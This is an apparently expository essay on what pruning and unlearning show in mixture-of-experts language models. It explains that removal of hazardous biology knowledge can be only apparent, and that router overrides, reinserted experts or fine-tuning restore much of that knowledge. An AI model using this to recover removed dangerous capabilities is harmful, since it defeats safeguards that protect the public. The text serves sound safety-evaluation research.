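Researchers who have correctly located a fact might expect to change it most easily there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested this in older dense language models. It used causal tracing, which adds noise to part of a factual sentence and then restores the model's original hidden states in one place at a time. The places where this brings back the right answer seem to carry the fact. The study then tried to edit facts by changing the weights in different layers.

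Causal tracing was a very poor guide to where edits would work. It explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone. Results were similar whether edits changed one layer or five. Tracing and edit success were most clearly linked in an editing task whose input contained the same kind of noise as the tracing, so the link may have come from the noise.

Tracing may still have measured something real, because a fact can pass through many layers on its way to the answer and an edit can change it at any of them. Pruning raises a similar problem. If deleting an expert stops an answer, the expert may have stored the fact, passed it on or helped the model to recognise the question.

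### Lost ability, lost access and lost output

A pruned model that fails a test may have lost the ability being tested. It may also still have the ability but no longer be able to use it, or the only problem may be that its output is no longer stable enough to give an answer.

Unstable output is the easiest to check. Researchers can count loops, malformed answers and missing answers separately from wrong ones, as Martin and colleagues did for translation. They can also avoid having the model write anything by comparing the probabilities it gives to several possible answers. Or they can train it briefly on text unrelated to the tested subject. If its score on the subject recovers, the training must have restored something other than knowledge of the subject.

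Lost access is harder to detect, and MoE models have a version of it that dense models lack. The best evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen material, the forget set, while keeping the rest. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of unlearning in MoE models, tracked which experts two models used for the forget set during unlearning. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer had handled most of the forget set's tokens. In both models, the forget set's tokens gradually shifted to other experts during unlearning.

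The training could then reach its goal without erasing much. The original experts no longer received the forget set, so the training stopped changing them and altered their replacements instead. Zhuang and colleagues call this "fake unlearning". Qwen1.5-MoE's score on the forgotten material fell from 41.9% to 29.5%, and its general score fell further, from 59.8% to 33.9%. Freezing the router's weights didn't stop the shift in routing, because changes to the experts in one layer alter the hidden states that the next router receives.

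In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bypassed experts still held the knowledge. They overrode the unlearned model's routers to send each question to the experts that would have handled it before unlearning. Accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where guessing would give about 25%, rose from 26% to 37%. Some of the apparent forgetting was therefore due only to rerouting.

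Zhu and colleagues' own method limits how far unlearning can change a router. For each expert, it removes the part of an update that would change the expert's scores on ordinary text it already handles. It also stops the expert from displacing others on the rest of the ordinary text. With rerouting mostly prevented, forcing the model to use its original routing raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. This is good evidence against knowledge hidden by rerouting, but restoring the original routing is only one way to recover hidden knowledge. They also had no comparison model trained without the forget set, and they point out that such a model might route text quite differently from the original.

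The same thing could happen after pruning. Deleting experts in early layers changes the hidden states in later layers, so the later routers may stop selecting experts that survived. Researchers could check this by recording which experts the full model uses on a task the pruned model fails, then making the pruned model use the same experts wherever they remain.

### What general text misses

Unlearning studies also show why a deletion can look harmless when it isn't. Methods usually protect a model's other abilities by continuing to train it on general text, the retain set. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, point out that this protects an expert only when general text reaches it. For one common method, the gradient for expert i is

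$$-\,p^{f}_i\,\bar g^{f}_i + \lambda\,p^{r}_i\,\bar g^{r}_i$$

Here $p^f_i$ and $p^r_i$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, $\bar g^f_i$ and $\bar g^r_i$ are the average gradients from those tokens, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Suppose λ is 1 and the average gradients are the same size. If an expert runs on 40% of the forget tokens and 2% of the retain tokens, the pressure to forget is 20 times as strong as the protection.

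In each model, Xie and colleagues found several experts that forget text relies on heavily but general text may rarely use. Their method updates only those experts and gives more weight to the retain tokens that reach them. They report 9% better general performance than the strongest alternative at a similar level of forgetting. Raising λ for the whole model would be a poor substitute, because it would mainly add protection for experts that general text already covers.

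If a model rarely uses an expert on encyclopedia text, deleting that expert will barely change the model's score on such text, but the expert may still matter for chemistry homework or hospital records. To test selectivity properly, researchers should search a large and varied collection for text on which the model uses the deleted experts, and include that text in the control tasks. Otherwise, they may conclude that experts are specific to hazardous biology when all of biology depends on them.

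*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports some of this collateral damage. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU but account for 57–75% of the points the released biology models lost. So a deletion that has little effect on the overall MMLU score can still remove a noticeable amount of ordinary biology knowledge.

### Relearning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose that nobody could guess from other knowledge whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model has truly lost the answer, its weights should offer no clue to which year is right. In symbols,

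$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information between the weights and the answer.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They make the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Knowing the retraining facts doesn't help with the test facts, so a model that answers the test questions must still have held the answers after the unlearning. In experiments mainly on Llama 3 8B, a dense model, retraining on 628 facts brought accuracy on the other 157 back to at least 88% of the original model's level.

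The 88% overstates how much knowledge came back, because it doesn't allow for guessing. With four options, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, which is 42% of an original accuracy of 60%. Still, most of the knowledge had clearly survived. Deeb and Roger also found that facts added by brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so a method that deletes planted facts may not delete real knowledge.

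Newer studies disagree about whether unlearning can resist relearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) made the dense model Yi-6B forget material on which it had scored 78.90%. The score fell to zero, and rephrased questions, worked examples and lower numerical precision did not bring the material back, but relearning raised the score to 78.21%. Prompting alone is evidently a weak test of whether knowledge is gone. Relearning can prove that knowledge survived, but only if the training text leaves out the tested facts. Otherwise the model may just be learning them again.

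*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a much more durable result. Its method removed five topics from a model, which was then retrained on two of them and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered three questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining, eight after 600 and nine after 1,000. With a competing method intended to prevent relearning, accuracy on the forgotten material rose to 58%. Retraining is the obvious way to recover the removed knowledge, and here it mostly failed, though this doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

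Relearning speed can also help show whether pruning removed a capability, if it is compared with that of a control model. Suppose that a pruned model regains its medical knowledge from 50 examples. It may have kept much of that knowledge, or any good model might be able to learn the material from 50 examples. Deeb and Roger raise the second possibility as an objection to relearning speed in general. Comparing the pruned model with a control trained from scratch without medical text would help separate the two explanations. If the control needs 2,000 examples, the pruned model probably still held much of the knowledge. If both models need 2,000, pruning plausibly removed it.

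The control must also be about as capable as the pruned model in other respects, since a damaged model may learn everything slowly. Researchers can check for this by comparing how fast both models learn an unrelated new subject. Training a control from scratch for a large model requires another pretraining run, so researchers will mostly have to make the comparison on small models. The 2026 modular pretraining study, which trained a separate control for each capability, is a good example.

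### Pruning as proof of safety

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* is the most relevant case for anyone who wants to show that a harmful capability is gone. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Added experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
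| Added experts deleted, then light unlearning | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned before the final deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

After training designed to move the knowledge into removable experts, deleting those experts removed only about a third of the above-chance accuracy in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and a sixth in Gemma. The rest came from the parts that stayed, including the original experts and attention. Cutting experts from an ordinary model, which has had no such training, seems unlikely to remove more of the knowledge without heavy damage elsewhere.

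The light unlearning brought the scores close to chance. Ordinary fine-tuning, on instructions filtered to exclude life-science material, then returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their scores before the unlearning. Gemma recovered less than it had lost to unlearning. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, unlearning seems to have mostly hidden the knowledge, while the loss from deleting experts remained after fine-tuning.

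For the last row, the researchers put the added experts back, fine-tuned the whole model and then deleted the experts again, which removed much of the biology those experts had absorbed. This can help a developer who does all the fine-tuning before release. But once the weights are public, other people will fine-tune the model without the added experts, so the fourth row is a better guide to what would happen.

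Returning the added experts to the unlearned Qwen3.5, with nothing else changed, raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. This is strong evidence that the experts carry knowledge of hazardous biology, but not that the model without them has lost that knowledge.

A low score doesn't prove that a pruned model is safe. Developers who claim safety should let others try to restore the targeted capability in the exact model they plan to release, including by training it on related material. They should then compare the result with a model that never had the capability. Without these tests, they can say only that the model failed the questions they asked.

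### Matching the claim to the evidence

Claims about pruned models differ a great deal in strength, and so does the evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The smaller model can do the task | Good scores on new problems of the kind it will face, with broken outputs counted as failures |
| The task needs these experts | Deleting them harms the task even when different sets of other experts remain |
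| These experts are specialised for the task | The harm exceeds that from many matched random sets, and other tasks of similar length and format are spared, including tasks that use these experts |
| The capability is located in these experts | All of the above; other sets can't do the task, realistic replacement outputs also break it, and restoring the experts brings it back |
| The capability is gone | Retraining restores it no faster than it teaches a comparable model that never had it |

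A double dissociation strengthens the claim of specialisation but doesn't replace the random sets, which the DeepSeek-R1 deletions lacked.

A compression engineer needs only the claim in the first row. Someone who wants a translator that fits on one GPU doesn't need to know whether the deleted experts could also translate. It helps if many sets of experts work, since the search has to find only one. Recovery tuning also helps, as does calibration text that closely resembles the model's future work. The engineer's main comparison is with other models of the same size, such as a small model trained for the task or the full model at lower precision.
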